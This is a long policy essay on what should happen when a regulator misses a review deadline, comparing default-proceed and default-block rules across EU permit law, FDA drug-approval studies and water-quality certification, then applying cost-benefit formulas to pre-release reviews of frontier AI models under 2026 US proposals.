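Congress could return to letting chemicals through when the regulator doesn't act within 90 days. EU member states have less freedom, because EU law can require them to examine an application before granting permission. In *Commission v Belgium* (2001), the European Court of Justice applied that principle to five environmental directives, covering waste, water pollution, groundwater, air pollution from factories, and the assessment of large projects.

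In the Belgian regions of Flanders and Wallonia, the law treated an application as refused if the first authority did not answer in time. If the applicant appealed and the higher authority also failed to answer, the law treated the permit as granted. The Flemish government argued that tacit permits were rare and that officials, knowing the consequence of not answering, always examined each application thoroughly.

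The court held that the directives require national authorities to examine every request individually, and that tacit authorisation is incompatible with them. Belgium did not contest the failure and relied on the new rules it was preparing. A system that could grant a permit without an examination breached the directives even if officials had been as careful as Flanders claimed, so the judges did not ask how often they had neglected an application.

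For groundwater, the court relied on an earlier ruling that each investigation must end in an express prohibition or authorisation. Read literally, that ruling also excludes refusal by silence, though the case against Belgium concerned only permits granted by silence.

The judgment did not end the practice quickly. In July 2003, more than two years later, the European Commission sent Belgium another formal warning to comply (Agence Europe, 2003). The environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, said that citizens were entitled to expect "proper and express consideration" of activities that might affect them (*Procedure tegen België wegens niet-naleving EU-richtlijnen milieubescherming*).

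## How the default changes what agencies and applicants do

If the Flemish government was right that officials finish reviews to avoid granting applications by silence, a default-proceed rule has an advantage. Critics expect reviewers to rush, refuse filings as a precaution, or find ways to pause the deadline. There is evidence for several of these responses, but much of it comes from agencies that faced deadline pressure without any change in their default.

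### Six applications for a reviewer who can finish four

Suppose a reviewer receives six applications on the first of each month and must decide them all by the end of the month, but has time to finish only four. The reviewer starts January with no backlog and takes applications in the order they arrive.

| End of | Received so far | Decided so far | Default-proceed: begun without a decision | Default-block: still waiting |
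|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| February | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| March | 18 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| April | 24 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| May | 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| June | 36 | 24 | 12 | 12 |

Both rules leave 12 applications undecided at the end of June. Under the default-proceed rule, those 12 activities have already begun, and the reviewer starts July with no backlog. Under the default-block rule, the 12 applicants are still waiting, and the reviewer will not open an application filed on July 1 until October. Only six of the 24 decisions under that rule came on time, all in January and February.

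Under a default-proceed rule, a sensible reviewer would triage applications. Suppose six arrive each month, one of them is dangerous, and the reviewer has time for four. A reviewer who picks four at random will miss the dangerous one in a third of months, so two dangerous activities will probably begin over six months. A reviewer who can identify the riskiest four in advance will miss none. The threat of a lapse is a strong reason to triage, which is the best argument for the Flemish position. But triage works only if reviewers can recognise danger before they do the review.

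The reviewer could also decide all six applications by spending two-thirds of the usual time on each. Nothing would begin without a decision, but the decisions would be worse. Or the reviewer could return two applications a month as incomplete. If the applicants refile a month later, the reviewer receives eight in February and ten in March, and by the end of June has returned 12. These 12 would otherwise have been late, but the official record lists them as returned. Asking applicants to agree to extensions has the same effect.

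More applicants will file if they benefit from a missed deadline. With eight applications a month instead of six, 24 activities would begin without a decision by the end of June, instead of 12. Long filings also help applicants. At six applications a month, if long filings slowed the reviewer to three decisions a month, the total would rise from 12 to 18. A filing with little information gives the reviewer little to object to, unless the law treats missing information as a ground for refusal, as the FDA's rules for first drug trials do. An applicant could also wait for a month when the office is short of staff. If the office closed for all of March, six activities would begin without a decision that month instead of two.

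Under the default-block rule, applicants have good reason to file complete, readable applications. As the wait lengthens, some will offer concessions to get an answer, such as accepting limits the reviewer might not have been able to justify. Others won't file at all. The reviewer can leave an awkward application undecided, which amounts to a refusal without reasons. This gets worse if a manager judges the office by its share of on-time decisions, because the reviewer could make all 24 decisions on time by always taking the newest applications first and never opening the other 12.

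### Why a deadline might make decisions worse

Most research on agency deadlines examines time pressure while the default stays the same. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, studied how federal agencies write rules, including whether agencies with a deadline used different procedures, heard less from the public or finished sooner. When an agency misses a deadline for writing a rule, the old rules usually stay in place, so nobody gains permission from the delay. A later review counted their article as one of two broad studies showing that deadlines lead agencies to write rules faster. Even so, Mastrodimos (2023) reported that federal agencies had missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines.

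*The Downside of Deadlines* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2009) presents a mathematical model of a regulator deciding when to approve a product. The regulator doesn't know how good or how dangerous the product is. Evidence about quality arrives steadily but is noisy, while accidents are rare and sudden. The regulator approves the product when its estimated value first crosses a threshold, and treats approval as hard to reverse.

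For quality, the regulator's remaining uncertainty after time *t* is

V(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

where *s* is the uncertainty at the start and σ² measures how noisy the evidence is. Suppose that *s* is 1, σ² is 4 and *t* counts months. Uncertainty falls to 0.40 after six months and 0.25 after twelve, so a regulator who approves at month six is accepting 60% more uncertainty than one who waits the full year.

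Carpenter and Grimmer then add a reward for deciding by a set date, or equivalently a penalty for missing it. On average the regulator decides sooner but wrongly approves more products, and the error rate can climb steeply as the reward grows. A deadline can also make the timing of decisions less predictable over a wide range of conditions. One explanation is that the regulator rushes some decisions to meet the date, while cases that miss it no longer earn the reward and can remain undecided. Their model has one regulator and no politicians or companies that adapt, so it can't capture the tactics in the queue example.

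The model also treats a missed deadline as harmful to the regulator, and it keeps the product off the market until the regulator approves it. Under a default-proceed rule, a missed deadline puts the product on the market, so a cautious regulator might respond to the deadline by refusing more often. The model doesn't address this possibility.

### Drug approvals just before the goal date

The best-studied case is the FDA's marketing reviews. The agency risks losing fee income if it decides fewer than 90% of applications by their goal dates. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The fees also paid for many more reviewers, so the goal dates don't explain all of the drop.

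*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined 1,034 drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. It estimated the chance that a drug still under review would be approved in each month, adjusting for the agency's staff numbers and for differences among the largest companies. For priority drugs with a six-month goal, the chance was eight times higher in month six than in month four, then fell nearly twelvefold by month eight. Before the goals existed, approvals had been unusually rare in month six.

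For standard drugs, approvals peaked in month 12 when the goal was 12 months, and in month 10 after the goal changed in 1997. It is hard to explain this shift by anything other than the goal, although the drop just after month 10 was not statistically significant. The drop in approvals after the goal date also fits the FDA's incentives, because a drug that had missed its date could no longer count towards the 90%, so the agency had much less reason to hurry with it. The reviewer in the queue example takes the newest applications first for the same reason.

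Carpenter and colleagues left out drugs that the FDA never approved, partly because the agency did not consistently release data on them. Their study therefore can't show whether reviewers reject more drugs as the deadline approaches. They thought rejections involved different incentives, because a rejection just before the deadline often returns the work to the company and poses much less risk to the agency's reputation. If so, a reviewer short of time can meet the deadline by rejecting the drug.

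### Are rushed approvals less safe?

The argument over safety began in March 2008, when Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They reported that 14% of drugs approved shortly before the deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market or gained a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a drug label.

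The FDA replied almost at once that it could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the agency's drug centre, also said that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the goal date. If so, approval near the deadline is normal and the study's comparison group is unusual. But only 88 of the 314 drugs in the corrected study counted as near the deadline. The two sides may have counted differently. The 2012 paper measures time from a drug's first submission, but a company that resubmits after a rejection gets a new goal date, so some drugs that Carpenter's team placed far from a deadline may have been close to a later one.

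The correction came that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that Carpenter admitted omitting four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA's records had also missed many. The new figures were 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13) and 5% of the 226 others (about 11). The gap barely changed in percentage points, but the ratio fell from nearly 5:1 to 3:1, which shows how much a few disputed labels could change the result.

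In the 2012 follow-up, Carpenter and colleagues compared 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They adjusted for the disease each drug treated, its priority status, how many drugs already treated that disease, the company's experience and the year of submission. For drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline, the odds were 3.27 times higher for a later boxed warning and 6.92 times higher for a safety withdrawal. These estimates are imprecise, since the reported standard errors imply 95% ranges of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. Drugs approved near a deadline also had more safety alerts, but the difference in discontinued dosage forms was not significant.

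FDA economists disputed this study as well. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli said that it left out obvious confounding factors and used data with several clear errors, and that the link was neither robust nor significant once they corrected both. For *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, a larger FDA team, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), used the agency's internal database to follow 219 drugs. Eleven later left the market for safety reasons and 30 gained boxed warnings. Mezher (2017) reported in *FDA Officials* that the team could not predict either outcome from how close to its goal date a drug was approved. Priority drugs were about three and a half times as likely to gain a boxed warning, but doctors also accept more risk from drugs for serious conditions.

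With so few withdrawals and warnings, the FDA team could easily have missed a moderate effect. A separate study in the medical journal *JAMA* also counted the agency's safety communications. Its abstract, reproduced in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, reports 123 safety events affecting 71 drugs over a median of almost 12 years. Drugs approved near the deadline had these events at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). Drugs with the shortest reviews had fewer events than the rest, possibly because easy drugs take less time to review. Rushing to finish difficult reviews may cause harm.

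The main objection to all these comparisons is confounding. Reviewers may take until the deadline to decide on a drug because the evidence is unclear, and such a drug is more likely to cause problems later. Carpenter and colleagues tried to address this by matching drugs with similar characteristics, but nobody can match drugs on doubts that reviewers never wrote down. However, their comparison group included drugs whose reviews had run past the deadline. If the difficulty of the cases alone explained the problems, we would expect many of those drugs to have them too.

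The two sides also disagree about what more time would achieve. The FDA team concluded that these safety problems may not be detectable before a drug goes on sale, in which case another month of review would not have caught them. Carpenter and colleagues suspect the damage happens in the last weeks, when the agency writes the label and consults outside advisers. In a 2003 survey by federal inspectors, FDA staff complained of a rush to finalise labels. Drugs reviewed after the goals began were significantly less likely to go before an advisory committee, although the evidence that this drop was larger just before a deadline was weak.

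Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 fee law and found no significant difference in how often they received boxed warnings. This is evidence against a general decline in safety, but it doesn't rule out a problem in the last weeks of review, since extra staff could have improved other reviews at the same time.

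Regulators can rush without an official deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea and found that 18.64% came in December, more than twice the share an even spread would give. Approvals also surged at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Officials seem to like finishing work before a break, whatever the legal consequence of missing a deadline. In Cohen and colleagues' working paper, drugs approved just before these informal deadlines were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths.

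The bunching of approvals is much better established than the harm, though I think the harm is more likely than not. In all the American studies, the drug stayed off the market if the FDA missed its date, so these studies show that reviewers can be tempted to hurry even under a default-block rule if something else, such as fee income, depends on being on time.

### Restarting the clock

Reviewers and applicants often agree to pause the review deadline. Issuers of securities file delaying amendments, and chemical companies suspend their own reviews. The FDA's Frances Kelsey delayed thalidomide without the company's consent by declaring its application incomplete every 60 days. These tactics turn a default-proceed rule into something close to a default-block rule, or make it harder to see how late a default-block review is.

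Under section 401 of the US Clean Water Act, a company that wants a federal licence for a dam must first ask the state to certify that the project will meet water-quality standards. If the state doesn't act within a reasonable period, at most one year, it waives certification and loses the chance to attach conditions. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) still has to decide whether to license the dam.

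A year can be too short to review a large dam, so companies and states worked around the limit. Shortly before the year ran out, the company withdrew its request and resubmitted it, and both sides treated this as the start of another year. PacifiCorp, which owned dams on the Klamath River in California and Oregon, did this for about a decade. In 2010 it formally agreed to the practice with the two states, as part of a plan to remove the dams. Its old licence had expired in 2006, but it could keep running the dams on annual licences, so it lost little by waiting.

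The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream, was not part of the agreement and asked FERC to rule that the states had lost their authority over certification. FERC refused, but the D.C. Circuit sided with the tribe in *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC* (2019). The company had sent a letter each year withdrawing and resubmitting the same request, and the judges held that such a letter could not start a new one-year review period. They noted that 27 of the 43 licence applications then before FERC were waiting for a state's certification, four of them for more than a decade. They did not decide what would happen if a company withdrew its request and filed a genuinely new one.

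The parties who agreed to the delay were best placed to complain about it, but neither wanted to. An applicant may accept a delay because it would otherwise probably be refused, or because, like PacifiCorp, it can carry on as before. The people who lose from the delay may have no part in the agreement. Lawmakers who let applicants agree to extend a deadline should therefore consider who else relies on it.

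States could still turn down requests within the year. California's water board did this "without prejudice", meaning that the applicants could try again. In *Turlock Irrigation District v. FERC* (2022), the D.C. Circuit held that such a refusal counts as acting on the request, even if the board hadn't reached the merits, so the state kept its authority. The applicants got a prompt answer but were no closer to a licence. Critics of default-proceed rules predict this kind of precautionary rejection, though it does give the applicant a decision to challenge.

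A drafter can make these tactics harder, for example by allowing only one extension of fixed length, or by requiring the reviewer to list everything missing from a filing at once. But a reviewer with too little time and no lawful way to get more will have to refuse approval, rush the review or let the deadline pass.

### Silence as consent in Europe

The European Union's 2006 Services Directive set a default-proceed rule for a wide range of businesses. Article 13 requires national authorities to decide applications to provide a service within a reasonable period that they fix and publish in advance. If they don't reply in time, the authorisation is treated as granted. They may extend the period once, for a limited time, and must give reasons. The clock starts only when the applicant has supplied all the documents, so officials have some room to delay it by calling a file incomplete.

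The directive's general rule is default-proceed, but a country can choose a different rule where an overriding public interest justifies it, including the legitimate interests of third parties. The exception is therefore broadest where a mistake would hurt someone other than the applicant.

Under Spain's 2015 general administrative procedure law, an agency's silence counts as consent unless a statute or EU law provides otherwise or the activity may damage the environment. Once a request has been granted this way, any decision officials issue must confirm it. But the approval is void if the applicant lacked the essential requirements for the right in question. A company that starts work without a signed permit therefore takes a legal risk that the permit would mostly remove, and a cautious company may prefer to wait.

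Italy's general rule also treats silence as consent, with exceptions for matters such as the environment, health and cultural heritage. Applicants still had trouble proving that they had a permit, because banks, buyers and other offices wanted a document. In 2021 Italy required authorities to certify on request that the deadline had passed. If the authority doesn't supply the certificate within ten days, the applicant can write a declaration instead.

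The Netherlands gave officials more chance to correct approvals that took effect because they missed a deadline. Under its general rule, an authority can add conditions to a deemed approval, or withdraw it, within six weeks of announcing it, if that is necessary to prevent serious harm to the public interest. From 2010, Dutch law also treated silence as consent for ordinary building and environmental permits, which authorities had to decide on within eight weeks, with one possible six-week extension. If a neighbour objected to a deemed permit, the applicant could not use it until the authority had ruled on the objection.

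The Dutch then reversed that choice. Since January 1, 2024, under a new Environment and Planning Act, applicants no longer get such a permit automatically when the decision is late. Dutch law separately makes a late authority pay the applicant a penalty that grows daily for up to 42 days. Unlike the refund that EPA owes on a late chemical review, this gives the authority a reason to hurry after the deadline has passed, though only until the penalty stops growing.

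A change like this could help researchers study the effect of the default itself, which the drug studies can't do. Dutch municipalities handled the same kinds of permit before and after the switch, so comparing their refusals, extensions and late decisions could show how officials respond when a missed deadline no longer results in a permit. But the new Act also changed much else in planning law, and the American chemicals reform of 2016 has the same weakness. Isolating the effect of the default would require a group of permits whose default changed while the other rules stayed the same.

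## Weighing a wrong release against a needless delay

Lawmakers have to choose a default without that evidence. When a regulator misses its deadline, a default-proceed rule may allow a harmful release, and a default-block rule may delay a harmless one. A short formula compares the two mistakes. People will dispute the estimates in it, but it shows which ones matter most.

### One lapse, five numbers

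Suppose a frontier AI hold has lapsed and the reviewer hasn't finished. The right-hand column holds invented figures, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that finishing the review would reveal a severe defect | Unknown |
| H | Expected harm of releasing a model with that defect | $50 billion |
| r | Share of the harm that a recall cannot undo | 0.5 |
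| L | Cost of each day's delay | $5 million |
| T | Extra days the reviewer needs | 30 |

If the developer waits, the delay costs L × T, or $150 million. If the developer releases the model, the reviewer keeps working and orders a recall if the defect turns up. Half of the $50 billion is then beyond repair, so a defective release costs $25 billion. The defect exists only with probability p, which makes the expected cost of releasing p × r × H. Releasing is the better choice when that is smaller than the cost of waiting, or, dividing both sides by rH, when

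p < LT / (rH)

With these figures the threshold is $150 million divided by $25 billion, or 0.6%, so the developer should wait if the chance of a severe defect is more than about one in 170. If a recall could undo nine-tenths of the harm instead of half, r would be 0.1 and the threshold would rise to 3%, or one in 33, even though the reviewer would know no more about the danger.

The calculation assumes that somebody finishes the review after the release. If the reviewer ends the review once the deadline has passed, the defect will be discovered only through the damage it does, and r will be closer to 1. At r = 1 the threshold falls to 0.3%. A shutdown has the same effect for as long as it lasts.

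Days already spent waiting don't count, since nobody can get them back. This makes it easy to justify waiting again and again. If the reviewer asks for 30 more days on day 30 and another 30 on day 60, the threshold is 0.6% both times. But p should change as the review progresses. Suppose p was 1% at the start, and the reviewer has completed half of the checks, enough to catch half of all severe defects, and found nothing. The chance that the remaining checks would reveal one is now about 0.5%. If those checks need 30 days, the developer should go ahead. If they need only 15, the threshold halves to 0.3% and waiting is worthwhile. If the review has stalled, p stays where it was.

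### What waiting buys

The idea that caution has a measurable value comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can, in some important cases, lower its net benefits, and that an efficient policy will then usually restrict the activity. In their standard case, a government can preserve a piece of wild land this year and still develop it next year, but it cannot undo development.

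The same reasoning applies to a lapsed hold. Suppose the invented figures stay the same, p is 1%, and a sound model would bring society $1 billion in benefits and a defective one none.

- Releasing now is worth 99% of $1 billion, minus 1% of $25 billion, which is $740 million.
- Never releasing is worth nothing.
- Waiting 30 days and releasing the model only if it is sound is worth $990 million minus the $150 million cost of delay, or $840 million.

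An analyst who compared only the first two would release the model. The third is worth $100 million more than release, because it avoids an expected loss of $250 million at a cost of $150 million. Economists call the value of learning before committing the option value, or quasi-option value. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) defines it as the expected value of the best choice after learning, minus the value of the best choice made without learning. Before subtracting the cost of delay, it can't be negative, because someone who has learned something can still make the choice they would have made otherwise.

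Fisher stressed that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD manual on cost-benefit analysis, likewise says that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. The delay from a default-block rule is therefore worthwhile while someone is reviewing the application. Nobody learns anything from a year's delay if the application sits unopened.

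A more serious difficulty is that the 1974 analysis assumes information about the consequences arrives with time whether or not the development goes ahead, which *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) calls "independent learning". Some facts emerge only after release. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) studies the extreme case, in which a regulator learns an activity's true effects only by allowing it and can later undo it at a cost.

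Suppose, again with invented figures, that an activity is equally likely to gain society $2 billion in its first year or to lose it $3 billion, and that the later years together matter four times as much as the first. On average the activity does harm. But if the regulator allows it and undoes it after a bad first year, the good outcome is worth $10 billion and the bad one costs $3 billion plus the cost of undoing. Allowing it is then worth an average of $3.5 billion minus half the cost of undoing, so the regulator should allow it if undoing it costs less than $7 billion. In general, Ottaviani and Wickelgren found that blocking in advance is right only when the activity is harmful on average and undoing it costs more than some threshold. If the bad first year lost $30 billion instead of $3 billion, the regulator should block the activity even if undoing it were free.

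The two theories disagree about lapses only when they differ on where the missing information can be found. If a reviewer can find the defect with tests, waiting is a small burden for the protection it gives. Waiting for the review does little good if only real use would reveal the defect, and the main concern is then how much harm the first users could suffer. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani, 2022) compares liability, withdrawal and prior authorisation when learning continues after release, and concludes that authorisation should be lenient wherever lawmakers use it. That advice suits activities where evidence of harm arrives in time for someone to act on it.

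Applicants can also make their actions harder to undo. Ottaviani and Wickelgren give the example of Facebook, which began integrating its platform with WhatsApp's after buying it, making a break-up costlier. A developer that expected a late objection could likewise make its model harder to withdraw. A default-proceed rule could guard against this by requiring the developer to keep the model recallable until the review is over. But the threat of reversal will also deter some companies from starting worthwhile projects. This is the best argument for a deemed approval over an expired waiting period, since a deemed approval is harder to revoke.

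Delay can also be irreversible. The OECD uses the example of climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but so may the damage done while governments wait for better science. *Regulatory real options*, an essay from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a think tank, applies the argument to regulators, whose rules are rarely repealed. A patient's death during a needless delay is as irreversible as a death caused by a bad drug. The formula can account for this if L includes such losses, but they are easy to leave out because nobody can name the people who bore them.

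### When the default changes how often lapses happen

The comparison so far has assumed that the review lapses. But the evidence on agency behaviour suggests that a reviewer may work faster if a lapse releases the product. Suppose that 10% of reviews lapse under a default-proceed rule and 50% under a default-block rule. These figures are also invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

The expected loss per filing is then 0.1 × prH under default-proceed and 0.5 × LT under default-block. Default-proceed is better when p is below 3%, five times the earlier threshold of 0.6%. If r were 0.1, the threshold would be 15%.

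The rule that costs least overall can require the more expensive decision after a particular lapse. At p = 1%, releasing after a lapse costs $250 million on average and waiting costs $150 million, so everyone would want an exception. Averaged across all filings, however, the default-proceed rule costs $25 million per filing and the default-block rule costs $75 million. The default-proceed rule works by making lapses rare, and it will stop working if reviewers come to expect an extension whenever they are late. A legislature that would always grant an extension should adopt a default-block rule from the start.

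The fivefold gain also depends on the faster reviews being as good as the slow ones. Forty in every hundred reviews now finish on time instead of late. If a quarter of those hurried reviews would miss a severe defect, the threshold falls from 3% to 1.5%. If all of them would, it falls back to the original 0.6%. The threshold would also fall, from 3% to 1.8%, if reviewers refused another 20% of filings as a precaution just to beat the deadline and each refusal delayed the applicant by 30 days.

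Triage has the opposite effect. If reviewers let only the less worrying files lapse, and those are half as likely as the average file to contain a hidden defect, the threshold doubles to 6%. Applicants can undo this by burying their worst problems in the longest filings.

### Making the better-informed side speak

Contract lawyers have a different way to choose a default. *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen, 2006) traces it to Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, who wrote in 1989 about contracts that leave something out. The law usually fills the gap with whatever most people would have agreed to. Ayres and Gertner noticed that it sometimes picks a term the parties would not want, which they called a penalty default. Its purpose is to make the side that knows more raise the subject and negotiate something better, revealing what it knows.

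Karkkainen, a law professor, applied the idea to regulation. In his version, a harsh background rule applies unless the company shows the regulator an alternative that protects the environment at least as well. In one of his examples, Congress wrote a ban on putting hazardous waste in landfills that would take effect if EPA missed its deadlines for setting treatment standards. He calls this a penalty default "on a time fuse". The deadlines were EPA's, but the ban would fall on the companies, so they had a reason to help EPA finish instead of stalling it.

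When a review deadline passes, it matters who holds the missing information. If only the developer has the test results the reviewer needs, a default-block rule makes the developer hand them over. If the reviewer has found a problem but has not raised it, a default-proceed rule forces the reviewer to object. The FDA's rule for first drug trials does both, because the agency can object on the ground that information is missing.

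Neither default can extract information that nobody has. An overloaded reviewer who never opened the file has no objection to reveal, and the public bears most of the penalty for the silence. The theory is also hard to apply precisely. Ayres himself later pointed out, in a reply to a critic, that in a simple model the best rule can depend on subtle differences in each side's negotiating costs. People drafting a statute can rarely see those costs.

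### Where the formula can mislead

The two sides will seldom agree on p. Suppose the developer puts it at 0.1% and the reviewer at 2%. One approach is to choose the action with the smaller maximum regret. If the reviewer is right, releasing costs $350 million more than waiting. If the developer is right, waiting costs $125 million more than releasing, so the developer waits. In this formula, that amounts to comparing the midpoint of the two estimates, 1.05%, with the 0.6% threshold. But this approach rewards exaggeration, especially by the reviewer, because the developer can't go below zero, while a reviewer who claims 10% can force a delay alone. A long record of decisions, such as EPA's on new chemicals, where it blocked production in about 1% of completed notices, helps to restrain both sides.

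The developer and the public also face different costs. If $4 million of the $5 million a day that the developer loses goes to rivals who serve customers just as well, the public loses only $1 million a day and the threshold drops to 0.12%. If users would have gained far more from the model than they paid for it, L is higher and so is the threshold. A developer worth $10 billion can't pay for $25 billion of damage. It compares a $150 million delay with a loss of at most $10 billion, so it would choose to release at any p below 1.5%. Because the public's threshold is only 0.6%, the developer's willingness to release is weak evidence that release is safe.

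The calculation stops being useful when the possible harm is very large. At H = $5 trillion the threshold is 0.006%, or about one in 17,000, and no reviewer can tell that from one in 1,700. Waiting would then always be the better choice, even after a completed review, since no review can rule out a risk that small. Someone who believes that H is effectively unlimited therefore has an argument against any release, whatever the default. For such cases a statute needs a named official who must decide what evidence is enough, because no estimate of L or T will settle that question.

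Rivals matter because a hold prevents only harm that would not otherwise occur. If a competitor is about to release a model with the same defect, and 80% of the damage would occur regardless, the threshold rises from 0.6% to 3%. Developers will be tempted to make this argument every time. It is stronger when the law covers only one company or country than when every serious competitor faces the same hold, and it fails if rivals' models don't have the defect.

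Finally, the reviewer partly chooses T. A reviewer who keeps asking for two more weeks holds the threshold at 0.28% indefinitely, while one who admits to needing a year raises it to 7.3%, so honesty about a backlog strengthens the case for release. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) gives a reason to expect such delays. In its model, a regulator whom others will judge with hindsight limits or delays approval even when no new information is coming. Lawmakers should therefore base T on how long past reviews took and be sceptical of the reviewer's own estimate.

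### More than one default in a statute

The formula also helps explain why the FDA has opposite defaults for the same drug. The dollar figures are invented, but their relative sizes are roughly right.

| | First trial, 50 volunteers | Sale to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a day's delay (L) | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Extra days needed (T) | 30 | 30 |
| Harm from a severe defect (H) | $100 million | $20 billion |
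| Share that recall cannot undo (r) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Threshold for going ahead | 6% | 0.3% |

Delay costs ten times as much once the drug is ready for sale, but the possible harm is 200 times larger.

A default has to cover a whole class of filings, because nobody judges the individual case on the day of the lapse. Sorting filings into classes by risk can therefore lower the average cost of a lapse. Suppose half of all filings have a p of 0.1% and half have a p of 2%. If all must wait, each lapse costs $150 million. If all may proceed, the average cost is $262.5 million. If the safer half may proceed and the riskier half must wait, the average cost is $87.5 million.

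To get that saving, drafters have to sort filings by something they can see on the day of filing, such as how many people the product will reach or whether the applicant can withdraw it quickly. *Real Option AI* (2025), a theoretical paper on how AI companies time their releases, separates cheap, reversible patches from changes of direction that are costlier and harder to reverse. A statute could let a patch proceed when the regulator misses its deadline but make a wholly new model wait for a decision. Developers would respond by calling new models patches, so the reviewer would need the power to reclassify a filing and a short deadline for doing so.

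Reviewer capacity matters for all of these classes. The 3% threshold depended on the office being able to finish more reviews under legal pressure. If the office lacks the staff, half of its reviews will lapse under either rule, and the threshold for going ahead is 0.6% again. A legislature that wants the benefits of a default-proceed rule must also fund enough reviewers.

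## What frontier AI review rules and proposals say about a missed deadline

By mid-October 2026 Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An executive order asked US developers to cooperate voluntarily, while members of Congress, OpenAI and Anthropic proposed stronger measures. OpenAI's plan addresses a lapsed review in one sentence. Anthropic's plan and the main House bill put time limits on the government's stop power, so a stop ends if the government or a court misses its deadline.

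### Thirty days' access, if the developer agrees

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 told several departments to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which are AI models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the government sets with a classified test. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Participating developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", which are organisations that receive the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

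The 30 days run back from the date the developer picks for releasing the model to its partners. If that date is September 1, the government could have access from August 2 at the earliest. The order sets no minimum period of access, so a week would also fit its wording. It sets no waiting time between the release to partners and the release to the public.

The order does not say what happens if the government hasn't finished by September 1. Section 3 rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing or "preclearance", so the developer needs no permission and may go ahead. In effect this is a default-proceed rule, and a weaker one than the 30-day rule for drug trials, because the order gives the government no power to object even within the 30 days. The NSA has no time limit for deciding whether a model is covered, and the government has none for helping to choose the trusted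 partners. Section 5 says the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not use it to sue the NSA for an answer.

The departments had until August 1 to finish the framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The White House withheld it, so outsiders cannot check whether it fills these gaps.

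The length of the access period was contested. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's summary, compares the signed order with a May draft that the White House rejected. The draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Senator Mark Warner's bill, which opponents blocked on September 29, provided for 45 days' access. None of these periods determines what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. A right to examine a model for 45 days doesn't by itself oblige the developer to wait for a result, and if a bill specifies only how long access lasts, any wait by the developer ends when the access does.

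### Nineteen days offline

Ten days after the president signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, Commerce Department export controls took two of Anthropic's models off the market. Anthropic halted access on June 12. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned on July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

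The think tank LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI) wrote that the controls on one of the models, Fable, amounted to an order to withdraw it from the public entirely, and called the result a "de facto licensing regime". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the government had never used this tool that way before and had acted after an obscure and debatable evaluation of an alleged safety vulnerability.

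The two think tanks have different outlooks, but both complained about the lack of a procedure. The review had no time limit, so Commerce had no deadline to miss and Anthropic had no date on which it could expect its models back. An FDA clinical hold is also open-ended, but the FDA has deadlines for explaining it and for answering the sponsor.

The disclaimer in the executive order did not help Anthropic because it limits only what officials may do under section 3 of that order. A lapse clause would have the same limitation. If Congress let a developer release its model on day 31 because the reviewer hadn't answered, Commerce could still impose export controls on day 32 unless the law also prevented that. A default-proceed rule for frontier models therefore gives developers little protection without a clause saying which other powers the government may use afterwards. Anthropic's draft bill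 and the main House bill both contain such a clause.

### Release "without penalty"

On the day the president signed the order, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), in which it asks Congress to require that the most capable models be evaluated before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how risky the finished product is, and then recommend changes. CAISI could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them.

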